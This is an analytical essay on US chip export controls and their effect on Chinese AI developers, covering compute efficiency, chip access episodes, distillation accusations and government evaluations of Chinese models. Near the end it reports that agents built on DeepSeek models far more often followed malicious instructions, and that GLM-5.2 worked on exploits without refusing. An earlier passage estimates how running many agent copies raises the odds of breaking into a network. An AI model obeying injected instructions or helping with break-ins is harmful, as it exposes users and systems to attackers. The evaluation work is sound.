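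In a late 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up only once each, by a factor of about two, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, each developer may get this gain once, when it has the chips and the know-how. Chinese developers could get the same gain, and H20s could handle much of the computing.

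Models of this kind also reason at length before they answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer needs at least 40 times as much chip time.

More chips can also run more copies of a model. If one agent has a 1 percent chance of finding a way into a network, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99 percent chance. The true figures would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. Running more copies helps only if somebody can recognize a success. A hacker knows at once that a break-in has worked, but an intelligence analyst with 500 forecasts of a rival's plans can't tell which one is right.

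Generating synthetic data, meaning text that models write for training other models, takes less computing power than training on it. DeepSeek-V3 could write as many tokens as DeepSeek trained it on for about a third of the FLOP of its training run, though slow memory would make this take longer. Whether this would help is less certain. Patel and Han trained small models on the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. But that data came from people, and they did not test synthetic data, whose value they regard as an open question.

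Experiments probably matter most, but the computing power reported for a model usually excludes them. Allen testified to the House science committee that the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final successful run, which followed hundreds of experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025) cataloged 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. This suggests that chip controls can't stop Chinese researchers from finding better methods. But the other half required more computing power, and the amount needed for the demanding ones doubled each year.

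*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. With the same staff and four times the chips for experiments, progress would be 1.87 times as fast. The exponents are an assumption, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because research needs both ideas and the chips to test them.

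### How fast methods improve

An analyst judging the value of extra chips needs to know how quickly developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated this by first using the three Llama families to measure how much capability rises with training FLOP when methods stay the same. They then compared the best models of successive years and attributed to better methods any gains that the growth in FLOP couldn't explain. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year.

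The estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, and most of this uncertainty comes from the first step. The original Llama family gives a rate of 5× a year and Llama 2 gives 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2024 study of language models that put the rate at about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running openly published models that score equally well on a difficult science test. That figure measures improvement in inference, which may not happen at the same rate as improvement in training.

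Patel and Han's results imply an even slower rate. If the gains from data and model design multiply, methods became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Their training runs used at most 10^19 FLOP each, while DeepSeek-V3's used more than 300,000 times as much, and they tested only published methods.

Gundlach and colleagues think progress looks much slower in small training runs because many of the best methods work well only in large ones. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the kind of network that came before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But most of the later refinements they tested, such as new ways of normalizing the numbers inside the network, gave the same modest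 benefit at every size.

By extending these curves to the largest training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction supplied 88 percent of that improvement. At small scale, all the methods together gave less than a 100-fold improvement. The 3,360-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), looked for gains that grow with scale in past results and judged them negligible. But it compared models that differed in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained theirs under controlled conditions, so their evidence is stronger for the sizes they tested.

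机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capability in recent years. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models were among the best in the world when they were released. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the training figure includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

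With 10,000 H200s, a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 87 days. A Chinese company with that many chips could therefore match the size of some leading American training runs, but it would still lack the methods that made those runs so productive. 机器之心 also reports that Kaplan considers computing power perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret the numbers, since it wants American laws that apply above 10^26 FLOP to apply from 10^25, but it is also best placed to know how large its own runs were.

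### What four times the computing power is worth

Efficiency estimates can convert chips into time. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer with four times the computing power is ahead by the time it takes methods to improve fourfold:

ln 4 / ln 6 = 1.386 / 1.792 = 0.77 years, or about nine months

If two developers use the same methods and one always has four times as many chips, the other reaches each level of capability nine months later.

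How long a lead the chips give a developer depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The faster they improve, the shorter the lead, because a developer without the chips catches up sooner.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What four times the computing power is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 6 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 9 months |
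| 3.2 times | Price of running open models | 14 months |
| 1.9 times | Implied by Patel and Han's small runs | 26 months |

The months given above count only progress from better methods. The leading developers also make their training runs bigger every year, so their models improve faster than that. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, four times the computing power adds 0.23 units of capability, and the best models have been gaining 0.55 units a year. A Chinese developer that quadrupled the computing power of its training run would therefore gain about as much capability as American companies have been gaining every five months.

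The developer would also have to put all the extra computing power into training and find enough good data for it. But first it would need to gain four times as much computing power. Sales up to BIS's full H200 cap would add about 31 percent to ChinaTalk's count of Chinese computing power. If every Chinese training run grew by 31 percent, the gain would be less than two months. If the chips instead made the total three and a half times as large, as IAPS's baseline implies, the gain would be a little over eight months. The choice between these two baselines changes the estimate more than the choice between a sixfold and a threefold rate.

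Chips could be worth more than this if good methods need them. Suppose that quadrupling a run also makes the newest methods 1.5 times as effective, because they work better at large scale. The total gain is then 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is worth exactly a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training computing power. While T is smaller than A, capability equals T², so quadrupling the chips multiplies it by 16 and better methods add nothing. A developer in that position can't make up for missing chips by waiting for better methods, so the chips' value can't be expressed in months.

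The truth is probably nearer the mild case. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that a company could measure the effect by training a model with this year's methods on last year's amount of computing power, then working out how much computing power last year's methods would need to match it. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, the yearly gain drops from about 3.3 times to 2.5 when computing power doesn't grow. The paper is about whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips, and a Chinese laboratory under export controls faces much the same constraint. No company has published this measurement for a frontier model.

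If the developer used its extra chips for experiments, four times the research computing power would give it 1.87 years of progress in a year, by the formula in Tadepalli's article. After twelve months it would be more than ten months ahead of where it would have been without them, compared with nine if it had used the chips for one larger run, and the gap would keep growing. This calculation assumes the developer finds all its methods itself. Chinese laboratories can also adopt methods that others publish, so the real benefit would be smaller.

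### Can 100,000 H200s serve 800 million people?

IAPS based its claim about DeepSeek on an estimate of how many tokens each chip can produce. The claim implies 8,000 monthly users per H200, and simple arithmetic can show whether that's realistic.

If each person sends five messages a day and gets 500-token answers, each uses 75,000 tokens a month. A chip serving 8,000 people would then have to produce 600 million tokens a month, or about 230 a second around the clock, and a server with eight H200s would have to produce about 1,850 a second. If the server runs DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 gigabytes of parameters, its combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes a second lets it read the whole model about 57 times a second, adding one token to each conversation each time. The server would therefore need to handle about 32 conversations at once, or perhaps 100 at busy times if traffic then is three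 times the average.

That seems achievable, even allowing for the time the chips spend processing users' questions and retrieving the data they store on each conversation. So 800 million users is believable for short chats, but the number depends heavily on how people use the model. If the average user ran agents that wrote a million tokens a month, the same chips working at the same rate could serve only 60 million people. DeepSeek would also have to use all 100,000 chips to serve users, leaving none for research.

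The 800 million also isn't the gain over what developers could do without these chips. About 120,000 H20s would produce tokens just as fast if each server handled few conversations. But H20s have less memory. After loading DeepSeek-V3, eight H20s have 97 gigabytes left to store data from conversations, compared with 457 for eight H200s, so the H20s would struggle to handle long tasks for many people at once.

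The older H200s are also fairly competitive with the best US chips. Khan and colleagues estimate that using H200s costs about as much as using Blackwells for many kinds of inference, and up to five times as much for the work that suits Blackwells best. If the concern is how many people or agents a Chinese company can serve, H200s would therefore provide most of the capacity that newer chips would, at a higher price.

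### What a few months are worth

Five or nine months matter more if AI is advancing quickly. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that much of chip policy depends on whether AI is accelerating toward superintelligence or leveling off. If it is accelerating, they wrote, rivals would find the technology hard to copy quickly, so the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".

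A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) made the opposite case. It argued that a blockade made sense if a delay of a few years would let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. But it said scaling had "hit a wall", rival models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese developer Zhipu had built a good coding model entirely on Chinese chips. On this view, a short lead isn't worth shutting American suppliers out of the world's biggest chip market and leaving it to Huawei.

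AI progress has not hit a wall. In April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, mainly because of reasoning models. The prediction error (loss) of OpenAI's models has since been falling faster than ever. In November Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, almost 7 points above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released.

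A weaker form of the Brookings argument still holds, because AI can advance quickly without giving the leader a permanent advantage. If most progress comes from better methods and those methods spread quickly, a rival gets each new ability a few months after the leader, however fast new abilities arrive, and that delay hardly matters to a slow weapons program.

The American lead may, however, grow beyond a few months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes will fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. If the computing power used in training runs followed production, the ratio between the two countries would grow by a factor of 2.5, which would add six months to the American lead at a sixfold annual rate. And if AI takes over much of AI research,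 the developer with better models and more chips could improve both its methods and its models faster than its rivals. Sullivan and Feldman had this case in mind, and Davidson thinks the dependence of methods on scale would do little to prevent it.

Even a lead that stays the same length can be useful in cybersecurity. If an American model can find a class of software flaw nine months before a Chinese one can, software companies have nine months to repair those flaws. That helps only if American developers let defenders use the model early and the defenders work quickly. A lead also gives developers time to be careful. Anthropic said in November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models behave as intended). A company five months ahead of its nearest rival could take three six-week delays and still be ahead.

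## What happened in China when access to US chips changed

The United States has changed Chinese developers' access to its chips several times since 2022, and each change is a rough natural experiment. Analysts can compare what developers could buy or rent before and after, and look at the models they released. But analysts can't observe what Chinese developers would have done without the change, and developers everywhere were improving their methods over the same period, so every result has more than one possible explanation.

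### The H800 and DeepSeek

The October 2022 rules blocked the H100 but not the H800, a version with slower links between chips. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the October 2023 rules stopped the sales. DeepSeek released V3 fourteen months after those rules, and a month later it released R1, the reasoning model that shook US stock markets.

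Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining used 2.664 million of them, and most of the rest went into training the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get the widely reported cost of $5.576 million, which excludes earlier experiments.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3. It ran reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make a trial version and about 80 hours to make R1 itself, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to produce training data (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or just under $300,000 at the same rental price.

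*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists two more Chinese models trained on H800s: ERNIE 4.5 from the search company Baidu and MiniMax-M1 from the startup MiniMax.

| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, starting from V3 | 512 H800s | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 512 H800s | 258,000 | $0.53 million |
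| ERNIE 4.5 | 2,016 H800s | Not given | Not given |

Baidu and MiniMax released these models in 2025, more than a year after H800 sales ended. Chips last for years, and a developer needs time to install them, run experiments and train a model. The Chinese models released in the year or so after the October 2023 rules therefore mostly reflect chips bought before the rules took effect. DeepSeek also had older A100s, which it used for early tests of R1's methods. Its parent hedge fund had bought about 10,000 of them before the first controls.

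The H800's slower links seem to have hindered DeepSeek fairly little. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. Switching to H100s wouldn't have freed all 20 units, but even that would have added only about 18 percent to each chip's calculating power. The 2022 rules made more work for DeepSeek's engineers but left them with hardware nearly as capable as the H100.

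### What V3 can't prove

People have cited V3 as proof both that export controls fail and that chips no longer matter much. They usually compare it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that training Llama took 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and that Llama performed no better.

Meta put the compute used to train Llama at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 11.5 times V3's. The ratio of chip-hours was similar, so DeepSeek got about as much calculation out of each chip-hour as Meta did. DeepSeek needed fewer chip-hours because V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Meta had chosen a simple design that took a lot of compute to train, so the comparison with Llama makes DeepSeek's savings look larger than a comparison with a more efficient model would.

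Some people doubted that DeepSeek had reported its chip-hours honestly. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them against standard formulas, which predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. It concluded that V3 does not "somehow evade previous scaling laws". This makes the reported chip-hours believable and means DeepSeek could have expected a better model from a larger run. With ten times as many H800s, it could have trained a model with about ten times the FLOP in the same two months. The controls are meant to prevent that improvement over V3, but its size can't be determined from V3 alone.

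*Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that DeepSeek's V3 shows controls "cannot completely prevent" a country from building models near the frontier. That is true, but V3 is also consistent with a policy that delayed Chinese developers by nine months. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, so V3 is a poor test of whether a ban on those chips would have worked.

V3 was also the best result among many competing labs, so judging by it alone would overestimate what developers can usually do with 2,000 chips. Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 on almost the same number of H800s, but the model drew far less attention. Baidu didn't publish its chip-hours, so it may have trained for less time, but DeepSeek's staff and methods probably account for much of the difference.

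DeepSeek had more chips than the 2,000 it used for V3's final training run. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, the final run would have used about 4 percent of them, leaving the rest available for running experiments and serving users.

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its sources said that intermediaries installed servers in countries where the chips were allowed, waited for inspectors to check them, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and that the idea seemed far-fetched, but that it followed up every tip.

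Nobody has publicly proved the report that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia chips. But Nvidia's response to it is less convincing now that the company's inspectors have been unable to find certain chips at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia also has a motive to play smuggling down, since every case strengthens the argument for tighter rules on its sales. If the report is right, DeepSeek built its later models partly with the newest American chips, so those models can't show what a Chinese company achieves without such chips.

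### The H20s stop, and don't really start again

According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had about 1.3 million H20s on order for $16 billion in early 2025, or roughly $12,300 a chip. H200 buyers in 2026 paid about $27,000 for a chip with 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Compared with them, the H20 buyers were paying three times as much per unit of arithmetic speed but a little over half as much per unit of memory bandwidth.

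The buyers had no better legal choice at the time and might have bought whatever was available. But the prices and timing are more consistent with buying chips to run models than to train them. That February, Reuters reported that H20 orders had jumped because companies wanted to run DeepSeek's models.

The H20 could also do some training. IFP thinks Tencent may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a large language model, and calculated that training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay within a separate US limit on supercomputers. IFP wanted BIS to use that limit to block the new order. Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the government had done roughly that.

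Washington promised in July to reopen H20 sales to China, reversing itself within three months, but the supply hardly recovered. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July and only about $50 million in the next.

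Any effect of this is hard to see in the models. 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a Taiwanese summary of Reuters reporting, lists Moonshot's main releases six months apart: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

Stockpiles explain part of this. By IFP's count, China already had about a million H20s when the halt began. In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad.

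But release dates may not show the effect of losing a chip that is good mainly at inference, because the loss shouldn't delay a training run much. It should force companies to turn users away, and in January 2026 Zhipu did limit new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power. The same month Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. If Lin was right, a shortage of inference chips also slows research, because research and serving customers use the same pool of computing power. The effect would appear in models a year or two later, when it would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes.

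### Training on Huawei's chips

Some Chinese developers who could not get American chips have used Chinese ones instead. In April 2025 Huawei reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. By the standard estimate, that took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. So a Chinese company can complete a large training run without Nvidia chips.

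Huawei sells the Ascend chips, however, and its engineers know them better than anyone. DeepSeek struggled with them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascends for the successor to R1, but that because of persistent technical faults it had to train on Nvidia chips and use the Ascends for inference.

Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, entirely on Huawei hardware. The model is small, at around 16 billion parameters. Brookings also credited Zhipu with a good coding model made entirely on Chinese chips. Claims about large models need some care, because company statements and news stories often don't clearly distinguish between training a model on Chinese chips and running the finished model on them.

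Zhipu has strong reasons to stress its independence. The United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so it can't openly buy American chips, and Chinese officials like to hear that domestic chips are good enough. But Zhipu still seems to need American chips for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the November rule on rented American chips could delay the model. The rule wouldn't matter to Zhipu if it could get enough Ascend chips and train on them as well as it can on American ones.

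### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

Chinese developers got around both US and Chinese bans by renting US chips abroad. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is probably the most capable model developed this way. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in the model's development.

On July 22, 2026, a week after Moonshot released K3, the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company on X of breaking US export rules. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*). The GB300 is a Blackwell product, far more powerful than any chip BIS has allowed to be exported to China.

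Kratsios's words "acquired" and "accessed" are different accusations. Moonshot's supplier would have needed a license to ship it such servers in any country, but BIS had earlier advised that renting time on someone else's servers was outside the rules. Kratsios also qualified his claim with "likely", and he didn't say how many chips were involved or for how long, which an analyst would need to know to work out how much of K3 they account for. Officials were looking for ways to close the rental gap at the time, so the White House had a reason to present K3 as a product of American hardware.

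Moonshot's behavior supports the claim that it relies on such chips. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was seeking more Blackwells within days of the accusation, for a model much larger than K3. It would have had little reason to take that risk if Chinese chips or clever methods were enough.

### Distillation and better methods

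Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. He offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

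Nobody could pretrain a model of that size in 15 days. But the last stages of training are much shorter, and DeepSeek did all the reinforcement learning for R1 and its trial version in under 12 days. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days, since Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, is dated June 9. So Xian's reply rules out that K3 is a copy of Fable, but not that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers late in training.

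Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, matters here because it lets a developer benefit from computing power that somebody else paid for. DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic, to train smaller models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That model reasoned better than a version DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and it was cheaper to train.

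陳 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies responsible. That is about 250 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1, but several companies were involved, and many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it benefits from a high count. Moonshot had said in July that K3's performance came from original improvements to the model's design.

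Even a fraction of 200 million exchanges would be a lot of training data, and a Chinese model trained on it would seem to need fewer chips than it really did. An analyst who ignored this distillation would conclude that the lack of chips hadn't mattered.

Methods developed in China are harder to separate from the controls, because the controls may have encouraged them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied research papers and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After October 2022, Chinese research shifted toward ways of using less computing power, such as compressing models and making inference more efficient. Around major US policy changes, Chinese developers also began to copy language-model projects much more often in order to work on them. The weekly number of copies per project rose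 by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and their data can't establish causation. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and interest in language models surged everywhere. The comparison with American developers removes some of that effect, but Chinese companies had more catching up to do and might have reacted more strongly to ChatGPT even without the rules. If scarcity did push Chinese researchers toward efficiency, better methods made up for part of the loss in chips. American developers can also read about those methods and apply them with many more chips.

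### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule is too new to have affected any model, and data centers that were already above its limit have until about mid-February to get a license. So far there are only forecasts, some from people with a stake in the outcome, and a few decisions that cost money.

Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The timing of the rule does not explain the missed date. One source told Reuters that the delay was partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source mentioned the rule only as something that could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times reports. On November 23 Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match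 models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 may not harm Zhipu much, but the company has an incentive to make this claim while its flagship is late.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter. That would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer falls six months behind when it has only 41 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The forecast therefore makes sense if well over half of Moonshot's computing power comes from abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies as a whole get about 30 percent of their computing power from abroad, but Moonshot prefers foreign suppliers.

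Moonshot may not lose access to US chips entirely. BIS may grant licenses, and Moonshot has been renting more in Europe. It also needs a license to rent large amounts there, but it might stay below the limit at each site. The company plans to discuss training on Chinese chips too. Brookings predicted in August 2025 that scarcity would push China to rely on its own chips sooner. This seems to be starting, at least at Moonshot, although according to 陳's account, domestic supply can't fill the gap.

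The company has already canceled a $150 million deal to use Blackwells in an Indonesian data center, The Information reported. Nvidia's B300 rented for about $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a price index that The Business Times quotes. At that price, $150 million would pay for nearly 2,400 B300s for a year, enough for a training run of about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, more than twenty times V3's run. That many chips is also several times the new limit, which Cornelißen puts at about 330 of the slightly slower B200s.

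Other businesses have reacted too. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. The B300's rental price fell by 7 percent between the end of October and November 24. Chinese customers leaving the market may explain the drop, but a change that small could have other causes.

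Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the Malaysian bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that he expects new models to come "significantly" more slowly. He thinks the startups will suffer most. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu invested early in data centers inside China, while Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. The rule could badly hurt the company that made K3 while barely affecting a bigger one, a difference that a national average would hide.

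### What Chinese companies say and what they buy

Chinese executives have complained about access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He gave the interview to a Chinese publication before DeepSeek was famous, so he was probably not trying to influence US policy. However, the remark made DeepSeek sound well funded and unfairly held back.

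DeepSeek made a more technical admission in its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, where it wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading American models because DeepSeek had used fewer FLOP to train it. This admission carries more weight because a developer gains little by pointing out its own model's weakness, and because one would expect a smaller pretraining run to reduce a model's knowledge of facts.

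Lau said on Tencent's earnings call on November 18, 2026, that the new rule could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China." In May 2025 he had said that Tencent had enough chips for several generations of models. Both statements may be true, since chip stocks run down and models get larger. Both also suited Tencent, because in 2025 he had to reassure investors just after the H20 was banned, and in 2026 he could attribute slow progress to a rule that also set back its rivals. Executives of listed companies can get into legal trouble for misleading shareholders, which limits how far they can exaggerate.

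A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centers. Wu had more to lose by saying this, because investors value Alibaba partly for the growth of its cloud business. But he could now blame the rule if demand fell short. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, which sell better when Nvidia's are scarce.

The Moonshot and Zhipu forecasts came from anonymous sources, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. Someone at Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to excuse a late K4 in advance or to make the rule look harmful to American business. An exaggerated account could also help the rule's supporters in Washington, who want to hear that it works. But a startup that needs investors also has reason to play down its troubles, so it is hard to say whether the forecast overstates or understates the damage.

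The companies' actions are better evidence. They ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in 2025 and later more than two million H200s, rented chips across Southeast Asia and, if US officials are right, broke the law to get more. This suggests that they needed the chips. Orders can exaggerate demand, because a buyer who expects to receive only part of an order may ask for more than it needs. Rentals are less likely to do so, because companies pay for the chips by the hour.

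The Chinese government has behaved differently from the companies. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and has kept out the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, although China could use them. SMIC's factories are running at 98 percent of capacity, and Ho says buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

Officials in Beijing may accept weaker models for a year or two so that Huawei can keep its customers. A company such as Moonshot could fail in that time, so it would choose differently. Beijing's refusals are therefore poor evidence that the H200 would be of little use to the companies that ordered it.

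## What tests of Chinese models show

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so testers can run the models themselves instead of relying on what the companies say. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing center, has done this with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It is harder to work out how much the chips contributed to the results.

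### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.3

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, the May 2025 update to R1, and V3.1. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard tests) and compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

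In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It solved 40 percent of the hacking exercises in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. The gap was smaller in repairing faults in real software, where Kimi scored 56 percent and GPT-5 scored 63 percent, and Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. Kimi's answers to politically sensitive questions matched Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Extra chips would hardly change this censorship, though it matters to anyone choosing a model.

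The cost result had reversed by April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model with similar scores and prices, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. The differences ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro's capabilities about eight months behind those of the leading American models.

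CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The table combines the scores from this assessment with those from the V4 Pro evaluation. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets toward an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language.

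| Test (score in percent) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No score | 21 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench | 44 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 99 | 95 |

The Chinese models roughly match the American ones on mathematics and science questions but fall far behind in hacking and on PortBench. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it work on exploits.

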